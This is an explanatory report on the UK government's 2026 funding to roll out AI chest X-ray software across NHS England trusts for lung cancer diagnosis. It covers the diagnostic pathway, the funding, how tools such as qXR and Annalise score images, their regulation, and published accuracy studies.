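# The UK government's 2026 investment in AI for NHS cancer diagnosis

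## What the government announced and how lung cancer is diagnosed

Lung cancer kills more people in England than any other cancer. The first test for it is usually a chest X-ray, and the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health service, takes more than 7 million of those a year in England. Someone then has to read each one. That job falls to a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, or to a radiographer with extra training, and the written reading they produce is the report. Since 2023 the NHS in England has also been paying for artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses the same images and marks areas that could be cancer. In June 2026 the UK government promised to put that software into every NHS trust in England by 2029. (A trust is an organisation that runs one or more NHS hospitals or other services in an area.)

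### The announcement

On 10 June 2026, the UK government promised two sums of money in a press release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. The larger sum, £20 million, is for AI chest X-ray tools, which about half of England's trusts already had. The smaller, £8.1 million, is for research. It goes through the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the government's funder of health research, to six projects at 12 NHS trusts and one partnership of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England and Scotland.

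Those six projects cover heart failure, stroke, lung cancer, lung infections and tic disorders. The technologies include tools that analyse scans or heart recordings, tools that identify urgent cases, and digital therapy. Ministers said the technologies that work will spread across the NHS by the same route as the X-ray tools.

The government made three claims about the X-ray tools. One is that more than 4 million patients have had a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear because of AI. The trade publication Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) describes the same 4 million more carefully, as patients whose assessment the tools had supported. A tool can support an assessment without speeding it up, so the figure could count either patients who got a faster result or patients whose assessment involved the tools.

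With the tools, radiologists analyse scans in an average of 4 days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". In *AI rollout in NHS to increase*, a report for the radio station LBC, Quinn added that the data came from 25 trusts. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said a patient could expect an answer "in 4 days instead of 8", without mentioning that the 8-day figure was for the most complex cases.

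The last claim is the government's forecast that faster X-ray analysis will allow more patients to start treatment within 62 days of a GP referral. The press release describes the technology as "proven" but the timing figures as "early data".

The announcement's only patient story is about Peter Allinson, a 59-year-old hill walker from Manchester who didn't have cancer. He became severely breathless on a hike, and his GP referred him urgently. Doctors at Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust used the AI tool in assessing him, and he was on treatment within two weeks. He had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. His case shows that a chest X-ray can reveal many conditions other than cancer.

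### From a cough to a treatment plan

To see what a faster reading could change, it helps to follow a patient through the system.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, advises GPs on how to respond to possible symptoms of lung cancer. Cancer Research UK's *Lung Cancer Insights for GPs* summarises the advice. Patients with persistent cough, fatigue, shortness of breath or chest pain should have an urgent chest X-ray within two weeks, with some variation by age and smoking history. If a patient is coughing up blood without an explanation, the GP should refer them straight to the urgent pathway for suspected cancer. Most patients with possible symptoms of lung cancer don't get an X-ray within two weeks, and software that reads X-rays can help only after the X-ray has been taken.

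After the X-ray, the image joins a queue. The reporting time is the wait between taking the X-ray and completing the report. The National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway sets out what should happen from this point. A group of lung cancer specialists wrote this timetable, and NHS England, the body that runs the service, approved it in August 2017. The Roy Castle Lung Cancer Foundation's *The National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway aims to speed up diagnosis* lists the pathway's main targets, including a report within 24 hours and treatment within 49 days.

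If the report describes something suspicious, the next test is a CT scan, a detailed three-dimensional X-ray. Under the 72-hour rule, the patient should have the CT scan on the same day as the suspicious X-ray, or at most 72 hours later. To make that possible, NHS England's *Best practice timed diagnostic pathways* recommends "straight-to-CT" arrangements, under which the hospital acts on an abnormal X-ray itself instead of sending the result back to the GP. X-rays miss some cancers, so a GP who is still worried by the symptoms after a clear X-ray should be able to get the patient a CT scan just as quickly.

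NHS England's timetable puts the X-ray, report and CT scan in the three days up to day 0, when the patient is urgently referred for suspected cancer. The later steps are as follows.

- By day 3 a radiologist or lung physician goes through the referral and the CT scan. If the scan rules out lung cancer, the patient never needs to visit a cancer clinic.
- By day 6 everyone else attends a fast-track clinic, meets a specialist nurse and gets a plan for further tests.
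- By day 14 patients who might be curable are having those tests. They include a PET-CT scan, which helps to show how far a cancer has spread, and checks on whether the lungs and heart could stand treatment.
- By day 21 a team that includes a radiologist, a pathologist, an oncologist and a specialist nurse meets to discuss the results and the treatment options.
- By day 28 the patient is back in the clinic to hear the diagnosis and discuss treatment.

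Between the CT scan and the team meeting, most of these patients also need a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of the suspicious tissue. The laboratory first checks whether the sample is cancer and, if it is, tests it for the molecular markers that show which drugs could work.

NHS England puts five-year survival for lung cancer in England at 21% for 2016 to 2020, among the lowest in Europe. In 2020, only 29% of lung cancers with a recorded stage were at an early stage (1 or 2). David Baldwin, who leads NHS England's clinical advisers on lung cancer, gives a more immediate reason for diagnosing it quickly. Some patients' general fitness declines rapidly, and fitness is one of the strongest predictors of whether they get treatment. A delay of a few weeks can leave those patients too unwell to be treated.

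The timetable is guidance, so a hospital that takes five days to arrange a CT scan has not missed a national target. Under the 62-day standard, which is a national target, 85% of patients should start treatment within 62 days of an urgent referral for suspected cancer. The NHS publishes how often it meets that deadline. The Faster Diagnosis Standard gives the NHS 28 days from referral to tell patients whether they have cancer, and a third standard allows 31 days from the decision to treat to the start of treatment.

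The AI is used at only one step of this process, the reporting of the X-ray. It can act as a second reader, giving its findings to the clinician to check while writing the report, or its findings can be used to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The earlier steps (the GP appointment and the wait for the X-ray) and the later ones, from the CT scan to surgery, stay the same.

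The 62 days run from the urgent referral, which for many patients comes after the X-ray, and this affects the government's forecast. For example, if the report on an X-ray requested by a GP takes 8 days, the GP makes the urgent referral the next day, and treatment starts 60 days after that, the patient has waited 69 days since the X-ray, but the NHS records 60. If the report takes 4 days instead, the patient waits 65 days and the NHS still records 60. Faster reports can improve the official figure only when the referral comes before the report, as it should for someone coughing up blood, or when an earlier report also shortens the time between referral and treatment.

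The pathway allows 24 hours for the report, and the 4-day average is longer than the time it allows for the report and CT scan together. The comparison may be unfair, since the government didn't say how many of the X-rays in its average were urgent.

### Where the money fits

The £20 million is part of an existing scheme. NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* describes the original version, which provided £21 million for 12 imaging networks covering 64 trusts. These networks are regional groups of trusts that share scanning and reporting services. The fund prioritised chest X-rays because they are the most common test leading to a lung cancer diagnosis. Before that, the government had spent £113 million on testing and evaluating medical AI through a separate award scheme, according to *Diagnosis* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to a parliamentary question.

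Ministers have given slightly different figures for how many trusts the fund covers, but all are close to half. In that July 2025 answer, Merron gave 67 of England's 137 acute and specialist trusts. Two months later another minister, Dalton (2025), in *Cancer*, gave 11 networks and 64 trusts, or 49% of the total. In April 2026 Merron (2026), in *Cancer*, said the fund, still £21 million, was at work in "over half" of acute trusts. These figures count the trusts covered by the fund, and a trust can have funding for some time before it has working software. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues could not study the tools in use as planned in their evaluation of the rollout, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, because the first round ran late.

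According to Merron's 2025 figures, 70 trusts still did not have the software. If the whole £20 million went to them, each would get just under £290,000 to cover all costs up to 2029. They would get less if some of the money has to keep the software running in trusts that already have it. The government hasn't published how the money will be divided.

The government counts the fund as part of the AI Exemplars, a programme under the prime minister for using AI in public services. Ministers also link it to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Merron (2025), in *Health Services*, told Parliament that the prime minister had accepted all 50 of that plan's recommendations. The fund also falls under the 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, which sets out three shifts for the NHS: from hospital to community, from analogue to digital, and from treating sickness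 to preventing it. AI is one of the health plan's five "big bets" on technology, along with data, genomics, robotics and wearable devices.

*The National Cancer Plan for England* (2026), which the UK government published in February 2026, commits the NHS to meeting all three cancer waiting-time standards by March 2029. Under these standards, 80% of patients should receive a diagnosis or all-clear within 28 days, 85% should start treatment within 62 days of referral, and 96% should start within 31 days of the decision to treat. The commitment is ambitious, since England last met the 62-day standard in late 2015 and, according to the plan, the number of new cancers has grown by 15% since then.

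Four months before the June announcement, the same plan had promised the X-ray tools to every trust by 2029, funded from the capital for digital diagnostics in the 2025 Spending Review. The £20 million figure was new in June, but the money seems to be part of what the Treasury had already set aside, although the press release does not make this clear. It is also a small part of what the plan relies on to shorten waits. The government intends to spend £2.3 billion on diagnostics over three years, more than a hundred times as much, on things like new community diagnostic centres and longer opening hours.

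Under the plan, having AI in every trust is also supposed to let more people refer themselves for a chest X-ray without seeing a GP, a purpose the June press release left out. This might catch some cancers sooner, but it would also mean more X-rays to report, so some of the time the software saves could be spent reading the extra images.

The X-ray tools are separate from lung cancer screening, which the plan aims to roll out fully across England by 2030. Screening offers checks, with CT scans where needed, to people at high risk because they have smoked, whether or not they have symptoms. Of the cancers it finds, 76% are at stage 1 or 2, compared with 30% of those found outside the programme. The X-ray tools are for everyone else, mostly people who already feel unwell. The £20 million covers only England, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services.

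### How people responded

Cancer charities responded positively. Paula Chadwick of the Roy Castle Lung Cancer Foundation said that patients were already benefiting from faster reports. Gemma Peters of Macmillan Cancer Support called the announcement an important step forward. Michelle Mitchell, chief executive of Cancer Research UK, welcomed the move beyond individual pilots, but said that AI could help to speed up diagnosis only with "sufficient workforce, capacity and well-designed pathways". She had made a similar point in February, when the UK government launched the cancer plan, saying that meeting the 2029 targets would take a wide range of measures.

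Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed investment in "technologies that have been shown to improve patient care", but did not explicitly say that these tools had met that standard. He wanted clinicians to lead the rollout and evidence to guide it, and said that AI should support radiologists' judgement, not replace it. Matthew Hopkins of the NHS Alliance, speaking for NHS managers, said that trusts need capital, connectivity and training before they can use the tools safely. The Association of British HealthTech Industries, whose members sell technology to the NHS, supported the investment.

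All of these comments appeared in the government's own press release, so it is unsurprising that none is hostile. The news coverage added few other views. LBC and Digital Health quoted nobody critical of the plan. *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS*, in the GP magazine Pulse, came closest to criticism by noting that Cancer Research UK had warned earlier in the year that services were struggling with rising demand.

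The government's own statement to Parliament casts doubt on the word "proven". NICE, besides writing guidelines, assesses whether new technologies are good enough and good value for the NHS. In February 2026 health minister Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in *Cancer* that NICE was considering a possible evaluation of AI software for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer, "subject to evidence readiness and prioritisation". Less than four months later the government committed to the software for the whole of England. A health service can reasonably buy a tool before NICE has finished assessing it, particularly if the tool is cheap and a clinician still reads every image. But Mitchell's and Harden's conditions then matter more, because the government didn't wait for the usual check before deciding to buy.

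### After the change of prime minister

James Murray, who announced the pledge as health secretary, had only recently replaced Wes Streeting, who had written the cancer plan's foreword. Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister on 20 July 2026, less than six weeks after the announcement. His successor, Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, replaced Murray with Yvette Cooper, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026).

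No public statement confirming, changing or cancelling the £20 million seems to have followed, and there is no published account of any of it being spent. The nearest thing to a further commitment came under Starmer's government, just before the handover. On 8 July, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, 2026) reported plans for a major rollout of AI tools across the NHS within a £10 billion programme.

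Indirect signs suggest the pledge survives. The UK government's *National Cancer Plan for England* page is still online, now labelled as first published by the Starmer government. *Can the National Cancer Plan deliver faster care and better outcomes* (Sample, 2026), written for Cancer Research UK in August, treated the March 2029 waiting-time commitment as still in force.

In the Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026), published on 3 November, the new ministers promoted 125 additional CT and MRI scanners and AI software that shortens MRI scans. More than half of compatible MRI scanners already have the software, and every trust will get the chance to upgrade by 2029. The publication doesn't mention chest X-rays or repeat the June promise, though that may only be because the department had scanner statistics to publish that day. For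 now, the pledge is best treated as inherited policy that nobody has withdrawn. Its deadline is more than two years away, and there is no public record yet of how the money is reaching trusts.

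## How AI tools read a chest X-ray

The software the government is funding analyses a chest X-ray and lists possible abnormalities, usually marking where they are on the image. It doesn't diagnose cancer, and a clinician still writes the report.

Two of the products in NHS hospitals are qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, and Annalise, an Australian product that Harrison.ai now sells. qXR covers 29 types of finding, according to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Annalise covers 124, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026). Typical findings are a nodule (a small round spot), a mass (a larger one), an opacity (a patch whiter than it should be), fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. Most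 of these have several possible causes. An opacity, for example, can be a tumour or pneumonia.

### The limits of the image

A chest X-ray flattens a three-dimensional chest into one picture. Bones, heart and tumours all show up pale, so a tumour behind a rib can be very hard to see. Jones, Danaher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model*, write that the ribs and the mediastinum (the middle of the chest, which contains the heart) can obscure up to 40% of the lung tissue. The X-ray is even harder to read if the patient stands at an angle or doesn't breathe in fully. Earlier research that they cite found error rates of 20% to 50% for X-rays with visible signs of disease.

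Software might help find tumours that are visible on an X-ray, but it can't find those that leave no trace on the image. Bramley and colleagues cite a warning from England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch that up to 20% of lung cancers are not detectable on a chest X-ray. A tool that flagged every visible cancer could therefore still give up to one in five lung cancer patients a clear result.

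### How the software learns

Each tool is built around a neural network, a very long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developers feed in an X-ray and the network produces a score for a finding such as a nodule. A training program compares that score with a label recording whether the X-ray shows one, then adjusts the numbers so that the score would have been slightly closer to the label. After hundreds of thousands of images, the network gives high scores to X-rays that resemble the ones labelled "nodule". *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older programs, which relied on visual features that engineers designed by hand.

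The labels can come from radiologists or from software. For Annalise, three radiologists from a pool of 120 independently labelled each of 821,681 images, which came from Australia, Europe and North America. Qure.ai relied less on manual labelling. Its training set contained 4.4 million X-rays with their written reports, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* (Blake, Das and colleagues, 2023). Software extracted some of the labels from the reports, and radiologists drew others directly on the images.

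Extracting labels from text takes little effort, but it introduces mistakes. Matsuo and colleagues cite a public collection of 112,120 American X-rays, labelled using keywords in reports, in which later researchers found enough errors to make networks perform worse. Qure.ai used a different collection, and its radiologists may have partly corrected for such errors.

It also matters which patients' X-rays a network learns from. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* that about 66% of the training images for an earlier version of qXR came from India, 20% from Europe and 11% from the United States. Nearly half showed people under 45. The median age in their own sample, from Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust in the south of England, was 64. A network can still work well on patients unlike those it learned from,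 but its performance on them has to be checked.

In *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, a Glasgow study, Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026) looked for the qXR scores that best predicted whether a panel of radiologists would call an X-ray urgently suspicious for cancer. Two radiologists, working with Qure.ai, had picked five findings that seemed the obvious choices, including "mass". In the statistical analysis, the best predictors were a different set of four that did not include "mass": nodule, cavity, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and tuberculosis.

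Duncan and colleagues think the reason is that the images labelled "tuberculosis" in Qure.ai's training set happen to look like the images that Scottish radiologists find suspicious, and not tuberculosis itself. The name of a finding is therefore only a rough guide to what a high score means in a particular hospital.

### From a score to a flag

According to *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, an older version of qXR resizes the image, evens out differences between X-ray machines, checks that the image shows a chest, and then runs separate networks for individual findings. Annalise's software uses one network to identify the angle of the X-ray, another to score the findings and a third to mark where they lie, according to *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*.

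Each score is a number, which in qXR runs from 0 to 1. Someone has to set a threshold, and the tool flags any score above it as a warning to the clinician.

Two measures describe how well the flags work. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other.

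The Frimley evaluation illustrates the trade-off between missed abnormalities and false alarms. Kumar and colleagues, most of whom work for Qure.ai, ran qXR on 522 X-rays, of which two radiologists had judged 64 abnormal and 458 normal. An abnormal X-ray was one with any finding worth following up, not just cancer. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, qXR flagged 62 of the 64 abnormal X-rays (97% sensitivity) and left 346 of the 458 normal ones unflagged (76% specificity). A threshold of 0.15 would have caught all 64, but specificity would have dropped to 52% and false alarms would have risen from 112 to about 220.

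Hospitals can also choose which findings move an X-ray up the queue. In Greater Manchester, Bramley and colleagues tested Annalise in shadow mode, meaning the AI analysed real X-rays but its findings did not affect care. They compared three lists of priority findings using 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs and 1,282 older X-rays from people with confirmed lung cancer.

| Findings on the list | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of GP X-rays flagged | Flagged X-rays per cancer found |
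|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% | 23 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 39 |

The clinicians chose the list of 32. A list of 41 would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 cancers, but it would have flagged three-quarters more X-rays.

The last column may look strange next to a specificity of 79% because cancer is rare among these patients. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of the GP X-rays showed a detectable cancer. At that rate, 10 out of 1,000 people have cancer, and nearly all of them are flagged. With a specificity of 79%, about 207 of the 990 people without cancer are wrongly flagged too.

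The sensitivity figures are based on 1,282 cancers, all from X-rays whose original report had described something abnormal. The researchers excluded cancers that were invisible on the X-ray or that the first reader had overlooked, so the figures don't show how often Annalise would catch a cancer that a clinician had missed.

The threshold at which an AI tool flags an X-ray can depend as much on staffing as on medicine. In Glasgow, Duncan and colleagues tested capping the share of X-rays that qXR flagged at about 15%, because that was roughly what local radiology staff could handle. Compared with the threshold that gave the best overall balance, the cap lowered sensitivity by an average of 15 percentage points and raised specificity by 10.

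### One image's route through the hospital

Suppose a GP sends a patient with a persistent cough for an X-ray. A radiographer takes the image, which goes into the hospital's digital image archive, and an automatic rule sends it to the AI software.

Where the image goes next depends on the hospital's setup. At the five trusts that Woznitza and colleagues studied, the image was pseudonymised, with a code replacing the patient's identity, and sent to Qure.ai's software in the cloud. East Kent Hospitals University NHS Foundation Trust instead ran qXR on its own server for the evaluation by Blake and colleagues. *Annalise Enterprise CXR*, a supplier's listing, gives an analysis time of under 20 seconds.

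The result then goes back to the hospital. qXR adds a copy of the X-ray to the archive, with suspicious areas outlined and findings labelled. In the version of Annalise that Jones and colleagues tested, a window opened alongside the X-ray and listed findings as "priority" or "other", each with an indication of confidence. For some findings, it also highlighted the area on the image. If the hospital uses the tool to prioritise X-rays, an alert also goes to the reporting queue.

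qXR failed to analyse 113 of the roughly 3,000 X-rays in the Glasgow study. About half of those were outside the study's criteria, and the software couldn't fetch the other 59 from the server. Hospitals need a way to notice such failures, because an X-ray that the software never analysed looks the same as one it analysed but didn't flag.

Finally, the clinician opens the X-ray and writes the report, using information that the software may not have. In the test by Jones and colleagues, Annalise used neither the GP's referral note nor the patient's earlier X-rays. A radiologist who can see that a nodule looked the same years ago will worry about it much less. At Frimley, nipple shadows caused some of qXR's false alarms, and Kumar and colleagues thought that long-standing nodules and old rib fractures explained others.

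### Three uses for the same software

The same scores can do three quite different jobs in a hospital.

As a second reader, the tool could catch cancers that a radiologist misses. When 11 Australian radiologists used Annalise this way on 2,972 X-rays, they made significant changes to 92 reports (3.1%) and recommended extra imaging in 29 cases. These results are encouraging, but the radiologists judged their own changes, nobody checked whether the changes were right, and the group that ran the study had also developed the software. The radiologists also rejected at least one of the AI's findings in 390 cases, each of which took some time and attention.

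Prioritisation can shorten the wait for suspicious X-rays by moving them to the front of the reporting queue. The department still has just as many X-rays to report, so the others wait a little longer, including any that show a cancer the software missed. The benefit is smaller when the software is set to flag many types of finding, because moving 38% of X-rays to the front speeds up their reporting much less than moving 11%. Prioritisation also makes little difference in departments that already report every X-ray within hours.

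Autonomous reporting could save clinicians the most time, because the AI would report some X-rays without a clinician reading them. Kumar and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement, in which the AI picks out half of all X-rays as normal and radiographers report those. They estimate that radiologists could save two hours in a typical four-hour session, although some of that work would move to the radiographers. Autonomous reporting raises separate legal and safety questions, and the current rollout is for tools that support clinicians.

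Good results in one of these jobs don't show that the tool will do well in another, because the same mistake can have very different consequences in each. At Frimley, qXR failed to flag two abnormal X-rays. A later CT scan showed that one patient was fine, but the other had a nodule that turned out to be cancer. If qXR is a second reader, the radiologist still has a chance to spot that nodule. If it prioritises X-rays, the radiologist has the same chance, but later. If it reports autonomously, the patient gets an all-clear and no clinician looks at the image.

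An AI tool used as a second reader can be accurate on its own and still not help if clinicians ignore its correct flags or let wrong ones sway them. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare clinicians working with and without it.

The trial by Woznitza and colleagues found that prioritising X-rays with qXR's alerts did not speed up diagnosis. Clinicians could see qXR's marks on every day of the study, and only the alerts to the reporting queue were switched on and off at random. The trial therefore did not test whether the marks help clinicians catch more cancers.

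### Approval as medical devices

These tools are legally medical devices, and both have a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets the European Union's safety and performance rules. qXR is in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes, and so is Annalise, according to the supplier's listing. An independent body must review the manufacturer's evidence before a device in this class goes on sale. The manufacturer must state what the device is for, show that it performs as described and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and keep monitoring it once it is on sale.

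Britain still accepts the CE mark, although it has left the EU. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, says that around 90% of medical devices in use in Great Britain have one. Under *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026), manufacturers can keep selling devices that meet the EU's newer regulation, such as qXR, until 30 June 2030, which is after the government's 2029 deadline for the rollout. The MHRA has also consulted on recognising CE marks indefinitely.

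Approval covers only specific uses. Annalise has one intended use as decision support, in which it marks the image, and another for triage, in which it sets a priority level in the background and shows no marks. Neither would cover a hospital that let the software report X-rays on its own.

A manufacturer can get the mark without running a randomised trial or showing that patients start treatment sooner or live longer. It also doesn't have to prove that the tool is good value, or that it works equally well in Glasgow and Kent. So a product could be approved even though NICE, as Woznitza and colleagues report, found too little evidence to recommend such tools for reading chest X-rays. NHS England planned to collect the missing evidence by evaluating the tools after hospitals had started using them.

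Software also changes more often than most medical equipment, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. For example, when Kumar and colleagues ran the X-ray with the cancer that qXR 3.2 had missed through version 4.0, it found the cancer. One X-ray isn't enough to show that version 4.0 is better overall.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, published its recommendations for new rules on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission's view that current approaches suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time". The commission wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's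 blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The recommendations are not law, and the government said it would respond separately.

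## Accuracy tests on stored and current X-rays

About one in five chest X-ray reports for people with lung cancer do not flag a possible cancer. Supporters of AI hope it will reduce that share, which depends on how many cancers the software detects and how many healthy people it flags.

### The cancers that clinicians miss

Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021) traced 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds whose GPs had requested an X-ray in the year before the diagnosis (*Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*). For 376 of them (17.7%), whoever wrote the first report either judged the X-ray normal or described an abnormality they didn't think needed following up. The median time from that X-ray to diagnosis was 204 days for these patients and 43 days for the others.

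Other estimates are similar. *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy* (Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead, 2021) pooled five studies of patients with symptoms and reported a sensitivity of 81%. A second Leeds study, *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms* (Bradley, Hatton and colleagues, 2020), reported a lower sensitivity. It followed up 8,996 X-rays that people over 50 with symptoms had requested for themselves. The X-ray reports had picked up 86 of the 114 cancers diagnosed within a year (75.4%), with a specificity of 90.2%. A clear X-ray was still fairly reassuring, since only about 1 in 290 people who had one were diagnosed with lung cancer within the year.

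AI can't help all of these patients. Some tumours are invisible on an X-ray, and a few may not have existed yet when the X-ray was taken. In 230 of the 376 Leeds cases, the reader had described some abnormality and judged it harmless. If that abnormality was the tumour, software that marked the same spot would add no new information, though it might make the reader reconsider.

### NICE's assessment in 2023

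In September 2023, three months after the government announced the AI Diagnostic Fund, NICE published its first full review of this kind of software, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*. It was an "early value assessment", a review of a promising technology that still has little evidence to support it. It covered 14 products, including qXR and Annalise, as aids to clinicians reading X-rays requested by GPs.

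The reviewers found no relevant evidence for 10 of the 14 products, including qXR. The 11 studies they found for the other four all used old X-rays. Six compared clinicians working with and without AI, but didn't make clear who had referred the patients. The other five compared AI alone with clinicians alone, although the NHS doesn't use AI alone, and only one was about GP patients. People in emergency departments and on wards are more likely than GP patients to have cancer, and their cancers tend to be more advanced and easier to see, so software can look more accurate when tested on their X-rays. Some researchers also left out poor-quality images or very small nodules.

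Only two studies measured accuracy in detecting lung cancer itself, and both tested a product called Red dot. In one, the software significantly raised sensitivity. The committee also heard that junior doctors must meet a minimum standard before reporting chest X-rays, and that no such standard existed for AI.

NICE concluded that the software "should not be used for clinical decision making in the NHS" until there was better evidence. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it as long as a clinician reviewed every X-ray and the hospital evaluated the results.

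That advice has hardly changed. In February 2025 NICE took Red dot off the list because it was no longer available in the UK. Red dot was the only product in the original review with published accuracy figures for cancer. The guidance has a new number, but its recommendations still applied in July 2026, a month after the government's pledge.

A fuller assessment may come through a programme that NICE announced in February 2026. The NHS will pay for selected devices everywhere in England, as it already does for approved medicines. The first topics are a sponge test for oesophageal cancer and AI that analyses prostate and breast samples, according to HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll-out* (2026). Chest X-ray AI is only a possible later topic.

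The first round of the AI Diagnostic Fund is arguably consistent with the 2023 advice because it included plans for evaluation. A commitment to put the tools in every trust is harder to reconcile with that advice.

### Sheffield's test on consecutive patients

Six weeks after NICE's assessment, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) published *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, which addressed several of NICE's complaints. They ran Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, one of the 14 products NICE had assessed, on 5,722 consecutive GP-requested X-rays from one Sheffield hospital trust, without excluding any. The clinicians did not see the software's results. The researchers then checked which patients the hospital's specialist team had diagnosed with cancer, and found 92.

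The software flagged 60.9% of the cancers, and the ordinary reports picked up 66.3%. The software also raised 943 false alarms, compared with 110 for the reports. In about 70% of its false alarms, the software had marked normal anatomy, such as the end of a rib. If every flag had led to a CT scan, the software would have led to 999 scans and the reports to 171.

A chest radiologist re-examined the 92 X-rays and could see the cancer on only 75. The reports had identified 80% of those. About half of the 31 cancers that the reports missed were therefore invisible even to someone who knew the diagnosis. Even a perfect second reader could have added only about 15 cancers from 5,722 X-rays.

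Maiter and colleagues describe the software as underperforming and suspect that the cause is its training data, which came from a single South Korean centre. But its sensitivity and false-alarm rate were both within the range from the earlier tests. Three-quarters of the 800 X-rays in those tests showed cancerous nodules, whereas 1.6% of the Sheffield patients had cancer. When cancer is that rare, the same false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

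Samsung's tool also looks only for nodules, and software doesn't identify most lung cancers as nodules. A preprint, *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer*, reports that AI found a nodule on 32.7% of 4,408 X-rays from lung cancer patients. The AI found an opacity on 83.4% of them, but also on 45.4% of 107,065 X-rays from general referrals. qXR and Annalise cover many more findings than Samsung's tool, so the Sheffield result doesn't apply to them.

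### Greater Manchester's 96%

The best accuracy figures for a tool in the current rollout come from the shadow-mode study of Annalise at seven Greater Manchester trusts. Using clinicians' list of 32 priority findings, Bramley and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 95.87% and a specificity of 79.11%.

The sensitivity and specificity figures come from different patients. The sensitivity is based on the 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer, who had X-rays between June 2020 and June 2022, within six months of diagnosis. The specificity is based on the 13,802 consecutive GP-requested X-rays from June and July 2024.

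The researchers calculated how much more common each finding was in the cancer group. The shortest of their three lists contained the 18 high-priority findings that were more than five times as common there. The longest contained all 41 findings that the supplier and the clinical leads had classed as high priority. A panel of radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians cut these to 32 for the third list.

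The main problem is that the cancer group excluded every cancer missed in the original report. The clinicians therefore automatically score 100% on these 1,282 X-rays, and Annalise failed to flag 53 cancers that they had caught. Bramley and colleagues had a sensible reason for the exclusion. They were setting up a prioritisation tool, and moving an X-ray up the queue doesn't help if the clinician who opens it sees nothing wrong.

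Excluding cancers that are invisible on X-ray makes the reported sensitivity much higher. If a fifth of lung cancers are invisible and the software flags none of them, a sensitivity of 96% for visible cancers becomes about 77% for all lung cancers. By this rough estimate, the software does no better than clinicians in Leeds did without AI.

The specificity is also an estimate, because it rests on the assumed cancer rate of 1%. Changing that rate made little difference, as specificity stayed between 78.7% and 79.9% when the researchers tried 0.5% and 2%. A more serious weakness is that they measured the list's performance on the same X-rays they had used to choose its 32 findings. They call the result calibration, not validation, and warn that the tool could do worse elsewhere. The co-authors included staff from Annalise.ai and from Sectra, whose platform ran the software.

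Bramley and colleagues also give a negative predictive value of 99.95%, meaning that 99.95% of the people the software didn't flag had no detectable cancer. At their assumed cancer rate, even a tool that never flagged anybody would score 99%.

### Glasgow's test of urgent flags

Sensitivity looks much lower in the Glasgow study of qXR. Duncan and colleagues collected 2,881 current X-rays from GP and outpatient referrals between October 2023 and October 2024. They used 1,902 to find the best combination of qXR's scores and the other 979 to test it. They also tested it on 983 stored hospital X-rays from 2022 and 2023, mostly from inpatients.

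At least two radiologists reviewed each image to decide whether it warranted an urgent suspicion of cancer. They decided that 7.9% of the current X-rays and 9.8% of the stored ones did.

The first setup used the five findings that radiologists had picked with Qure.ai, each with a threshold that the company had set for this purpose. On the 979 test X-rays, it flagged 33 of the 77 suspicious ones, a sensitivity of 43%. The researchers' own formula combined four findings into one score and flagged 64 of the 77 (83%), but it also raised more false alarms. The software and X-rays were the same in both tests, so the difference came from how the hospital used the scores.

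The settings didn't transfer well either. A threshold meant to flag 15% of X-rays flagged 12.5% of the test set but 25.8% of the stored hospital set. A radiology department that copied its settings from another hospital could have twice as many urgent X-rays as it planned for.

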